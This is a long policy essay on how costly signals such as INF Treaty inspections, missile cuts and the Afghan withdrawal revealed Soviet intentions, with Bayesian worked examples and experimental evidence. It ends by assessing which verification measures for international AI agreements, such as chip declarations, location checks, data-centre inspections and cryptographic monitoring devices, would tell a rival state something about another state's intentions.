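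Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, told Time that nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections of American facilities would mean. The American demand of March 1987, like some earlier American offers, was therefore poor evidence that the United States was willing to be inspected. When the Soviets accepted, Washington had to find out how much inspection it was willing to allow.

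The Soviet acceptance may also have been partly a bluff. Dewey thought so and urged American negotiators to call it. He doubted that a country that kept foreigners out of 98 percent of its territory would ever permit such inspections. When the Americans narrowed their plan, the Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov praised the change and said that diplomats could now solve the remaining problems. His reaction and Moscow's long resistance over Votkinsk both suggest that the Soviets did not really want inspectors to be free to go anywhere.

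Dewey was wrong about how far Moscow would go, since it accepted inspectors at 130 sites and at the factory. Nobody knows whether it would have honoured the wider offer, because the Americans drew back before it had to. However sincere Gorbachev was, an observer in the summer of 1987 should have treated that offer as cheap talk, because it committed Moscow to nothing unless Washington agreed.

One way to judge a government's demand for intrusive inspection is to see whether it has prepared to be inspected itself. In March 1987 the American government had consulted its allies but had not settled the objections of its own agencies. But three days after signing the treaty, it concluded an agreement in which the five allied countries hosting its missiles consented to Soviet inspections. In the spring of 1988 it trained escorts in mock inspections. These steps were much better evidence that it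 was willing to be inspected than anything in the original demand.

The United States would have objected to intrusive inspection whether or not it meant to cheat. Under any president, the CIA and the companies that built the missiles would have wanted to keep Soviet inspectors away from their equipment. Moscow had made similar arguments when it refused Open Skies in 1955, and Western governments had mostly taken them as a sign of bad faith.

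Suppose a Soviet analyst saw a 40 percent chance that the United States was a security seeker rather than an expansionist, and thought that 80 percent of security seekers and 90 percent of expansionists would refuse to let inspectors go wherever they chose. The American retreat should then have lowered the analyst's estimate only to 37 percent, while going ahead should have raised it to 57 percent. Accepting such a demand is therefore informative, but the demand is a bad test of intentions because most peaceful states will refuse it, and a rival learns almost nothing from a refusal.

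A refusal of the narrower terms would have been more revealing, because the list of inspection sites left out most of the Americans' secret sites and the monitors stayed at the gates. Both governments accepted the terms, so that evidence does not exist.

### Telling the two signals apart

In the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States did and let in inspectors. These two concessions bear on different doubts about Soviet intentions.

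The cuts are evidence about whether Moscow wanted to threaten its neighbours, because an expansionist Soviet Union would have valued missiles that could reach every capital in Western Europe. Destroying them was therefore a larger step than the one at Stockholm. The difference is hard to measure, but warhead counts give a rough idea. Time put the two countries' long-range arsenals at roughly 24,000 warheads, which the superpowers were negotiating to cut in half. If half of the 24,000 were Soviet, that later cut would remove 6,000 Soviet warheads. The 654 SS-20s that the Soviet Union declared could carry 1,962, about a third as many.

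Under the payoffs used earlier, first-step stakes of one third would separate the two types if Moscow's trust in Washington was between about 12 and 17 percent. That range is wider than Stockholm's but still narrow.

The unequal cuts were also weaker evidence of peaceful intent than they seemed, even though Moscow destroyed a thousand more missiles than Washington. An expansionist government that relied on its armies might have welcomed a Europe with fewer nuclear weapons. Soviet planners had concluded by the mid-1970s that a nuclear war there would cancel their advantage in conventional forces. According to one of his generals, Akhromeyev reasoned in 1986 that if the Americans accepted the abolition of nuclear weapons, the Soviet side could make full use of that advantage. Removing the Pershings was a step toward abolition.

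Without inspections, an expansionist Soviet Union could have declared 654 SS-20s, hidden another 200 and given up much less than a security-seeking one that destroyed everything. With them, any hidden missile risked exposure whenever it was moved, and the Votkinsk plant could not easily replace the ones destroyed. Inspections therefore narrowed the gap between what a cheat and an honest state gave up, which made the cuts much stronger evidence of benign intent.

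Admitting the inspectors also gave away intelligence. At Votkinsk the Americans could count every SS-25, a strategic missile that the treaty didn't limit, as it left the plant. This loss would have hurt a peaceful Soviet government as well as a hostile one, and it probably explains the resistance in November better than a plan to smuggle out SS-20s does. Inspections at the other sites could reveal less, because most of those sites had to close or lose their missiles anyway.

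The inspections could therefore considerably reassure an observer worried about secret Soviet missiles, but they did not address fears of the Soviet army. The Soviet Union had proposed in June 1986 to cut conventional forces in Europe by a quarter, and Akhromeyev complained in February 1987 that NATO had not replied. The proposal had not led to the removal of any tanks by the time Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

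## Judging an offer: how Western governments read Moscow, and what experiments show

By early 1988 Moscow had accepted foreign inspectors at its army exercises and had promised to admit them to its missile sites. American officials disagreed about what these concessions revealed. By that summer President Reagan was calling Gorbachev a friend, while his intelligence agencies were still reporting that Soviet goals had not changed.

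Some disagreement was reasonable, because the officials had started with different levels of trust. The calculation a careful judge would have made helps show how much of it was reasonable.

### Three estimates

Anyone judging the offer needs a starting level of trust in the other state and two estimates: how likely a security seeker in that state's position would be to accept the proposed inspections, and how likely an expansionist would be to accept them.

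Suppose that trust, the judge's estimate of the chance that a state is a security seeker, starts at one third, and that the judge expects 70 percent of security seekers and 20 percent of expansionists to accept inspection. Among 300 such states, 100 would be security seekers and 200 expansionists, so 70 security seekers and 40 expansionists would accept. Acceptance therefore raises trust to 64 percent (70 of 110), while refusal lowers it to 16 percent (30 of 190).

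The earlier formula for updating trust assumed that every security seeker accepts inspection. If instead a share *a* of security seekers and a share *b* of expansionists accept, trust after acceptance is *ta* / (*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*). Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, and here it is 3.5. An inspection that nearly every state would refuse can still be informative if expansionists would refuse it more often than security seekers.

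The estimate for expansionists usually matters most and is the hardest to make. This table keeps the security seekers' acceptance rate at 70 percent:

| Share of expansionists that would accept | Trust after acceptance, starting from 33% | Trust after acceptance, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 44% |
| 20% | 64% | 28% |
| 35% | 50% | 18% |
| 50% | 41% | 13% |
| 70% | 33% | 10% |

A judge who finds two figures for the expansionists equally plausible should average them. If the figures are 20 percent and 60 percent, the average is 40 percent, and trust rises only to 47 percent.

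The judge should also write the estimates down before the other state answers, because afterwards almost any answer is easy to explain. The Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting their inspection proposals of March 1987, according to the National Security Archive. Surprise alone is no reason to trust a state more, since an act can be equally unexpected from a hostile state and a benign one. But an official who had predicted a refusal because the Soviet Union was hostile could not consistently decide after it accepted that a hostile state would have accepted all along.

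A series of concessions is also easy to double count, because a government that has accepted inspectors once will probably do so again for the same reason. If two acceptances were independent, and each was 3.5 times as likely from a security seeker as from an expansionist, together they would raise trust from one third to 86 percent. But if 95 percent of the security seekers that accepted the first inspection would accept a second, and so would 80 percent of the expansionists, the second acceptance raises trust only from 64 to 68 percent.

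### What American officials concluded

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies use to judge an adversary's intentions in her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She drew on more than 30,000 documents and on interviews with former officials. One of her three cases is the American view of the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1988.

Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger all distrusted Moscow at the start of that period. Weinberger was the most suspicious, and Reagan was closer to him than to Shultz, who did not think the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world.

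Reagan changed his mind slowly. In December 1985, a month after first meeting Gorbachev, he said that the new leader was still committed to traditional Soviet goals. His view changed little until mid-1987, when Gorbachev's acceptance of American terms for the INF Treaty began to shift it. Two further events persuaded both him and Shultz in 1988. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections by secret ballot, term limits and independent courts. At the Moscow summit that spring, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

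The INF Treaty's inspectors did not begin work in the Soviet Union until July 1988, so their findings cannot have influenced him before then, though the agreement to admit them may have. The Archive reports that Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification had become a symbol of growing trust. But Yarhi-Milo lists the unequal missile cuts, the Afghan withdrawal and the political reforms as Gorbachev's especially costly actions, and does not include inspection.

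Reagan also gave weight to evidence that had required very little sacrifice from Gorbachev. He was impressed when some people on lists he had handed over were allowed to emigrate, and he repeatedly cited his impressions from their four summits. Shultz believed Shevardnadze's private assurance, in September 1987, that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year.

These judgements turned out well, but the method behind them has a poor record. Yarhi-Milo also describes how Neville Chamberlain came home from meeting Hitler in September 1938 with the impression that he "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler, and he trusted this impression over the record of broken promises his colleagues pointed to. A leader who is good at seeming sincere can give that impression whatever his intentions, so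 it deserves very little weight.

Weinberger did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims, and in 2002 he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed communist. A very low starting level of trust doesn't fully explain this. Someone who began with a 1 percent belief that the Soviet Union was a security seeker, and thought the treaty, the withdrawal and the reforms were each 3.5 times as likely from a security seeker as from an aggressive state, would have reached 3 percent after the first and 30 percent after all three. Weinberger seems to have thought that these acts had no bearing on Soviet aims.

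### Why the intelligence agencies were slower

In their joint National Intelligence Estimates of 1985 to 1987, the American intelligence agencies acknowledged that Gorbachev wanted better relations, but explained this by his need to relieve pressure on the Soviet Union while preserving its influence and relative military power. They described his arms control proposals as propaganda. The agencies did not revise their view of Soviet aims until the middle of 1989. In an estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they still warned that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, might attack Western Europe without provocation.

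Yarhi-Milo argues that intelligence agencies infer intentions from weapons because they spend most of their effort counting weapons and know them best. The British chiefs of staff did the same in the 1930s. In the 1980s this made the American agencies too pessimistic, because they overestimated Soviet strategic forces and then treated the inflated numbers as signs of hostility.

Watching weapons makes some sense, since a government can change its intentions faster than it can build an army. But that is a reason to stay prepared, and the agencies were using weapons to judge what Moscow wanted. Concessions that left the arsenal mostly intact had little effect on their conclusions. They judged that the INF Treaty had not reduced the Soviet ability to fight a nuclear war, which was probably true but was little evidence of why Gorbachev had signed it.

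The agencies had only a limited effect on Reagan and Shultz, who relied on their own meetings, and Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, over the estimates. Suspicion can still do harm. The National Security Archive argues that Washington missed chances for deeper cuts and an earlier end to the Cold War, though it blames struggles within the administration more than any intelligence judgement. Trusting an expansionist Soviet Union could have done far more harm, and a state facing that risk can reasonably ask for strong evidence, but it should still give weight to the evidence it has.

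### Other reasons for Moscow to open up

People who doubted Gorbachev had three main explanations for his concessions. Each implies that an expansionist would have made the concessions too, so each should raise the judge's estimate of how many expansionists would accept inspection.

The estimates relied heavily on economic weakness as an explanation. The Soviet economy was falling behind, and easing the rivalry would let Gorbachev rebuild it and compete from a stronger position later. This is a serious argument about the missile cuts, but it explains inspection less well. Admitting inspectors saves no money by itself, and a weak state may want to hide its weakness, as Britain did between the wars. However, inspection was a condition of a treaty that might lead to savings. If the crisis meant that 90 percent of security seekers and 60 percent of expansionists would have agreed to inspection,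 acceptance would raise trust from one third to 43 percent instead of 64 percent.

A change caused by weakness may also be temporary. A government that gave up its ambitions because it couldn't afford them may return to them if it recovers the money. Its rival can safely cooperate in the meantime, but should prefer agreements that would take years to undo.

**Tactics.** In this account, Gorbachev wanted to win over Western opinion, slow Reagan's missile defence programme and weaken support for new NATO weapons. The evidence is good, since Yakovlev's memorandum of February 1987 recommended concessions largely on such grounds. But a sincere government also has to choose its moment and think about public opinion. Politburo members would probably make tactical arguments whether or not the government was sincere, so finding one should lower trust only a little. It is more useful to ask what the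 leaders were prepared to lose, because a government acting for show should choose gestures it could reverse once they had worked.

The Soviet leaders may have agreed to strict inspection because they expected Washington to back down. That could explain their sweeping offers in the spring and summer of 1987, but not the treaty that followed, under which American teams inspected Soviet missile sites.

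The three explanations can all be partly true, and none requires Gorbachev to have been an expansionist. They show that his acceptance of inspections in 1987 and 1988 was weaker evidence of his intentions than it would have been if the Soviet Union had been rich and secure, with nothing to gain from a treaty.

### What persuaded people more than inspection did

In a case study in his 2005 book, Kydd calls the INF Treaty the "first important costly signal" that Moscow was benign. In his account, later Soviet concessions, most of them in foreign policy, built on it. Yoder and Haynes knew of no other systematic empirical test of his theory before their own experiment. One case is limited evidence, especially because several large concessions came within about two years and their effects are hard to separate.

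Compare what an expansionist would have had to give up in each:

| Soviet step | What an expansionist would have lost | Why it might have done it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting missile inspectors, 1987–88 | The chance to hide banned missiles | The treaty removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes |
| Leaving Afghanistan, from 1988 | A neighbouring country it had invaded | It was fighting a long and expensive war |
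| Political reform at home, 1986–88 | Some control over its own people | The economy needed more initiative and less corruption |
| Cutting its forces in Eastern Europe, announced in December 1988 | Part of its advantage in a land war | It needed the money |
| Letting communist governments fall, 1989 | The empire it had held since the 1940s | Hard to say |

The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan mattered to Reagan and Shultz partly because Moscow had claimed since 1968 the right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger. Shultz saw the withdrawal as a breach of that claim. It was good but not overwhelming evidence of benign intent, since a government can give up a losing war and keep its ambitions. If 80 percent of security seekers and 40 percent of expansionists would have withdrawn, the withdrawal alone would raise the estimated probability that Moscow was a security seeker from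 one third to one half.

Eastern Europe was a much better test of Soviet intent than the inspection of missile sites, which provided only modest evidence. An expansionist Soviet Union would have wanted above all to keep the countries it already controlled, yet by the end of 1989 it had let most of their communist governments fall without sending in troops. If half of all security seekers and one in twenty expansionists would have done that, a Western observer's confidence that the Soviet Union was a security seeker would rise from one third to 83 percent. The loss of these governments also left Soviet forces less able to attack the West, which protected NATO even if Gorbachev's successors turned out to be hostile.

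Domestic reform is a less obvious signal of benign intent. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, let many more Soviet Jews emigrate, loosened censorship and legalised some private business. Some political scientists now argue that these steps began to build Western trust before the INF Treaty did, and that they worked because their value to Moscow hardly depended on how the West responded. A state that wants a free press benefits from having one whatever its rival does, whereas opening its bases to inspection may harm it if the rival is hostile.

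In the first-step game, the step has no upper limit on its size if it is a reform that benefits a security seeker in its own right and harms an expansionist, which depends on repression. A security seeker will carry out such a reform however little it trusts its rival. An expansionist will copy it only if its loss, *c*, is less than 2*t*, its expected gain from deceiving the rival later. With trust *t* at 10 percent, accepting inspections had to matter between 0.20 and 0.25 times as much as the later round to separate the types. A reform separates them if the expansionist's loss is at least 0.2 on the same scale.

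How a government treats its own people is an unreliable guide to what it wants abroad. Many governments are liberal at home and aggressive elsewhere, and an expansionist might relax its economic controls to afford a larger army. Whether a reform reassures also depends on who is watching. After the 1961 coup in South Korea, the new military government reassured Washington by suppressing communists, an illiberal measure.

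The timing is also less clear than the argument requires. Yarhi-Milo notes that Shultz and Matlock both thought Gorbachev had not yet shown by the end of 1987 that he wanted fundamental reform. If so, the early reforms may have improved the atmosphere, but the reforms that changed minds came in the summer of 1988, after he had signed the treaty.

### The programme that the missile inspectors never saw

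In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and production of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Moscow then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

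The Soviet biological weapons programme was still running in 1988, while American inspectors were counting missiles and living beside the factory at Votkinsk. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Gorbachev in 1990. When a British and American team visited several of the institutes in January 1991, its hosts denied having worked on weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation of the Biological Weapons Convention the following year.

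It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude that a state which opened its missile plants was probably honest about everything else. Even if the state really is a security seeker, accepting inspection is much stronger evidence about what inspectors can reach than about what they can't.

The Soviet Union's acceptance of missile inspections under the INF Treaty was weak evidence about whether it had a secret biological programme. Suppose a Western analyst had thought, before the treaty, that 90 percent of expansionist Soviet governments would keep such a programme, and that half of security-seeking ones would too, from fear that the Americans were hiding one. If the analyst put the probability that Moscow was security-seeking at one third, the chance of a secret programme would be 77 percent. If accepting the inspections raised that probability to 64 percent, the chance of a programme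 would fall only to 65 percent. Even if the analyst were certain that Moscow was security-seeking, the chance would still be 50 percent.

The discovery of the programme did not prove that Gorbachev was an expansionist either. On the same estimates, it should have lowered trust from 64 to 49 percent, a serious enough loss that a government that had relied on Soviet honesty in biology would have needed to change its plans. But Soviet scientists and generals had their own reasons to protect the programme, and Gorbachev's control over them was limited. How much he knew, and when, is still disputed. He can't be excused entirely, because by May 1990 at the latest he had received a memorandum about it from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defence industry.

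The game in the earlier sections treats a state as a single player with one type. But in 1988, some people in the Soviet Union were opening missile bases to foreigners while others were hiding anthrax from them, and both groups were carrying out official policy.

### The first-step game in a laboratory

Historical cases can't show what would have happened if Gorbachev had been an expansionist or if the stakes had been different, but an experiment can vary both. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play Kydd's game at Purdue University. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations, about 25 games per person.

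A computer paired the players at random in each game and gave each the payoffs of either a security seeker or an expansionist. Players knew their own type, the probability that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds) and the first-round stakes, which ranged from 0.2 to 2. After the first round they saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and said how confident they were. A correct guess earned 50 cents. They then played the second round, in which each could earn up to a dollar.

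The signal worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Both types cooperated less often as the first-step stakes rose, but expansionists stopped cooperating sooner. Security seekers sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Players' trust also rose more after a partner cooperated at high stakes than at low ones.

Averaged over the three levels of trust, about half of the players were benign. Given these percentages, cooperation at the lowest stakes was less than 1.5 times as likely from a security seeker as from an expansionist, while at the highest stakes it was more than 5 times as likely. By the rough measure used earlier, the Stockholm inspections mattered at most a tenth as much as the later cuts, which is below the smallest step in the experiment, so a judge who believed these results should have learned very little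 from the inspections.

Cooperation itself was much rarer than the model predicts:

| | Model | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of security seekers cooperating in the second round | 100 percent in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes | Just over 40 percent at the best stakes, averaged over all levels of trust |
| The same, when trust started at two thirds | 100 percent at every level of stakes | 54 percent at best |
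| Security seekers refusing a first step that was worth taking | None | 43 percent |

When trust started at one third, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at the intermediate stakes that should have suited them best. Kydd claims that security seekers can reassure each other however little trust they start with. His model allows for some failures to cooperate, because the range of suitable steps shrinks as trust falls, but real players had trouble even where the range was fairly wide.

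Some of the players who held back seem to have been too pessimistic, not just careful. Where cooperating was the better choice, security seekers who refused the first step raised their trust by 19 percentage points when their partner cooperated, while those who took it raised theirs by 25 points. Those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. At a starting trust of two thirds and first-step stakes of 0.6, refusing in the first round also earned less, an average of 65 cents compared with 91 cents for cooperating.

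The most useful figure for someone judging a real offer is probably the 43 percent of security seekers who refused in the laboratory, although they had no secrets to protect and the rules were in front of them. In the game, refusing a step of the right size proves hostility. But if 57 percent of security seekers and 20 percent of expansionists would accept an offer, a refusal lowers trust only from one third to 21 percent.

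The players were students with a dollar at stake, so these results are limited evidence about how governments decide whether to show a rival their missile plants. Yoder and Haynes think policymakers may well reason more carefully, in which case the model would describe them better than it described the students. Some students may also have chosen as they did because they disliked risk. But the experiment removed most of the difficulties that governments face. The players knew the stakes, the starting level of trust and whether their partner had really cooperated, and they still did no better as they gained experience. Governments would have to be much better than students at this kind of reasoning to make up for what they don't know.

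### Observers who see what they expect

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) found in *The Price of Peace* that people tend to accept a signal that fits their general outlook and dismiss one that doesn't, so the effect of a costly signal depends partly on who receives it. In the calculation at the start of this section, by contrast, two judges who agree on the acceptance rates revise their views in the same direction even if they start far apart.

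This can push observers further apart. Suppose a suspicious official starts with 20 percent trust and a more hopeful one with 50 percent. If both consider an acceptance 3.5 times as likely from a security seeker, they end at 47 and 78 percent, about as far apart as they began. If the suspicious official considers it only 1.2 times as likely, they end at 23 and 78 percent, and the gap nearly doubles.

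The finding rests on survey experiments, which measure how people react to a written scenario. Respondents have no intelligence briefings and no responsibility for the result, although studies have often found that elites and ordinary citizens react to such scenarios in similar ways. Weinberger's response to Gorbachev fits the finding, but Reagan's fits less well because he started with nearly the same views and changed them. A person's outlook therefore influences how they read an offer but doesn't determine it.

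Psychologists have also found that people usually give bad news more weight than equally significant good news, a tendency they call negativity bias. If governments share it, one hostile act will undo several reassuring ones. President Carter's reaction to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 looks like an example. He had signed an arms treaty with Brezhnev six months earlier, but within weeks of the invasion he decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist. Reagan needed more than a year and several Soviet concessions to move the other way.

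But the comparison is a poor test of bias, because an invasion is stronger evidence than a treaty and even an unbiased judge would react to it more sharply. Good behaviour raises trust gradually because most expansionists can behave well for a while, whereas exploiting a partner lowers trust sharply because few security seekers would do it. Nor was the reaction to the invasion automatic, since Carter's Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive. Carter also felt that Brezhnev had personally deceived him, which may explain the force of his response better than any general bias does.

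An observer can guard against some of this by choosing a test beforehand, together with colleagues who hold the opposite view. Reagan did something similar in 1987 when he publicly asked Gorbachev to leave Afghanistan, release dissidents and be more open about Soviet security policy. The other state will then know what the observer is looking for, so the test should be something an expansionist state would hate to do even if it knew that doing so would convince the observer. Leaving Afghanistan came closer to that than releasing a few prisoners.

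The test also has to come early enough to be useful. In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it went back on its naval agreement with London. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, six weeks after his army occupied Prague.

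## Choosing an AI inspection measure that would tell a rival something

A government that wanted to test a rival's intentions over AI could ask for a list of the rival's chips, a tour of its data centres, or a device that records what the chips compute. How much the government would learn from the rival's consent depends on how much more a state planning to cheat would lose by consenting than an honest one would. It would therefore learn very little from a rival's consent to some of the most intrusive measures.

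### What an AI agreement might limit

States could cap the number of AI chips each side holds, or limit the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. They could also require each other to test powerful models before releasing them widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to measure how far a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale release.

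The United States and China have so far agreed to something looser. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned it. If a rival can't check such a promise, a country can make it without intending to keep it.

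Checking any of the three limits means inspecting chips and the data centres that house them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are much easier to control than data and algorithms, which developers also need, because chips are physical objects. Few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so an agreement with the same scope would not affect smaller users.

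Nuclear inspection is the obvious model. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines accounts of declared material, site visits, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Most of these methods have a counterpart in AI, but environmental sampling does not. A swab can show what a plant enriched months ago, whereas a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that ran a weather forecast. Inspectors therefore have to watch the computing as it happens or have a record of it that the host can't alter.

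Most of the measures below check chips whose location both sides know. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could control those chips reliably, and that finding hidden chips will be the first task to become impossible as forbidden work needs less computing.

### Lists of chips

The simplest measure is for each government to declare how many AI chips it has and where they are, much as the INF Treaty made each side list its missiles. Any chip found elsewhere is then a violation. Inspectors can confirm the list by counting the chips and can leave cameras to show that none are moved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could start doing this at once if they let inspectors in.

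Chips can also report their location remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The host reveals only the chip's rough position and admits no inspectors. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of work by its employees Scher and Thiergart, notes that chips need better protection against tampering before the method could withstand a well-resourced government.

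Governments would learn less from a list of AI chips and their owners than they might expect, because much of this information is already public. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, without any government's help. It could trace another 1.12 million to China but not to a particular owner. A detailed Chinese list would therefore probably reveal more than an American one and be a somewhat larger concession.

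Location checks spread commercially in 2026, though their purpose was to combat smuggling. On 30 November Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software lets US Commerce Department auditors verify which chips a company has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, it covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Epoch's total. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites, but it had not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

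Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect a prohibited user has them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By early November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

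None of this is much evidence of any government's intentions. A cloud company in Malaysia installs the software because Nvidia requires it, and the reports serve American export controls. To signal its intentions, a government would have to declare its own chips to a rival, or to a body the rival trusts, when it could have refused.

Even then the signal would be weak. Counting chips stops a state from quietly moving them to another site, but doesn't show how it uses them. A government that planned to train a forbidden model in a declared data centre could submit an accurate list.

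### Inspectors inside the data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which one side can demand when it suspects cheating. Inspectors could count chips, look for signs of tampering and check the building's security. The technology for all of this exists, so the obstacle is getting the inspected side to consent.

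How much a visit exposes depends on what the inspectors may look at, and they can learn something useful from the wiring alone. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that a host divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers but not the constant updates that training needs. Inspectors would check and monitor the connections without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough.

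An honest state would still lose the use of those chips for large training runs that the agreement allowed, while a state that planned a secret run would lose all use of those chips.

Inspectors who could read the code would catch more, but they would also see the host's algorithms and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Scher and Thiergart are right that physical access can often make up for missing technology, but this kind of access brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because inspectors need to see what a rival would most like to steal. Private companies own many of these secrets, as they did in the American missile plants of 1987, and would probably object just as strongly.

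A government can reduce this loss before negotiations begin. Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI data centres next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections don't expose it. Keeping them apart would be weak evidence of peaceful intent, since there are other reasons to do so, but it would make a later refusal of inspections harder to excuse.

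Koopmanschap and Barten note that where monitoring can't give enough assurance, states could instead switch the chips off and verify that they stay off. An idle data centre exposes no code, but the host gives up everything the chips would have earned, so even a peaceful government would probably accept this only for some of its chips or for a short time.

### Devices that report without revealing

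A rival wants to know what the chips computed, and the host wants to keep its code and models secret. Harack and colleagues describe a way to satisfy both using a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Nobody can work back from the string to the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different string.

1. Devices on the data centre's network calculate a commitment for all the traffic they see and send only these strings to the rival.
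2. The host stores the full records.
3. The rival picks some of the strings at random and asks the host to produce the records behind them.
4. The host sends those records to a neutral data centre that the two states built and guard together, where neither can read the other's data.
5. Computers there confirm that the records match the strings, repeat the computation and test whether it broke the rules. The rival learns only the result.

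The rival doesn't need to check many records. Suppose the host has misreported one record in a thousand. A single random check has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the false records, but 3,200 checks have only a 4 percent chance of missing them all, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,200 times is about 0.04. These odds are the same whether the data centre produces a million records or a trillion. The example comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which gives a detailed design for one such device.

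The proposed device would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world. It is meant to stop the results of a secret computation from leaving without a record, though it wouldn't directly prevent the computation. It also depends on things the design doesn't supply, including physical monitoring of the building and a neutral facility to repeat the work.

The same facility could help with rules on deployment. A state could submit a secret model for safety tests, and its rival would learn only whether the model had passed. But passing doesn't show that a model is safe, and MIRI warns that in 2026 AI was still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it.

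States could not have put such a system into service in late 2026. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device, and Harack and colleagues think states might deploy devices of this general kind in as little as several months of focused work. The neutral data centre is harder, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get round the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress.

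Estimates of how long development will take in this field assume that somebody does the work. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could take less than two years to design and test one kind of monitoring processor, which would sit beside each AI chip. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still counted designing and manufacturing suitable monitoring devices among the open problems.

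### Checks built into the chips

Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets a chip run code on data that outsiders can't read and then prove to them which code it ran. Harack and colleagues see it as an alternative to the network devices because the chip itself can produce the commitments. Baker and colleagues think checks inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, since no other check is as close to the computation.

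If a chip accurately reported every workload, a state could not hide forbidden computing on it. But an honest host would need to be sure that it revealed nothing else, and a rival would need to be sure that the chip's reports couldn't be falsified.

New mechanisms would take longer than new devices. Harack and colleagues expect it to take several years for chips with these mechanisms to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing, and designers might need active help from companies such as Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei. Existing features are available now, but Baker and colleagues say insecure chips may need replacing.

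### The people who work there

A secret training project needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might reveal it. States could agree to protect employees who report violations to an international body, and to let inspectors interview staff. These programmes need no new technology, so states could set them up sooner than any of the devices. The programmes could also expose any kind of violation, including one at an undeclared site.

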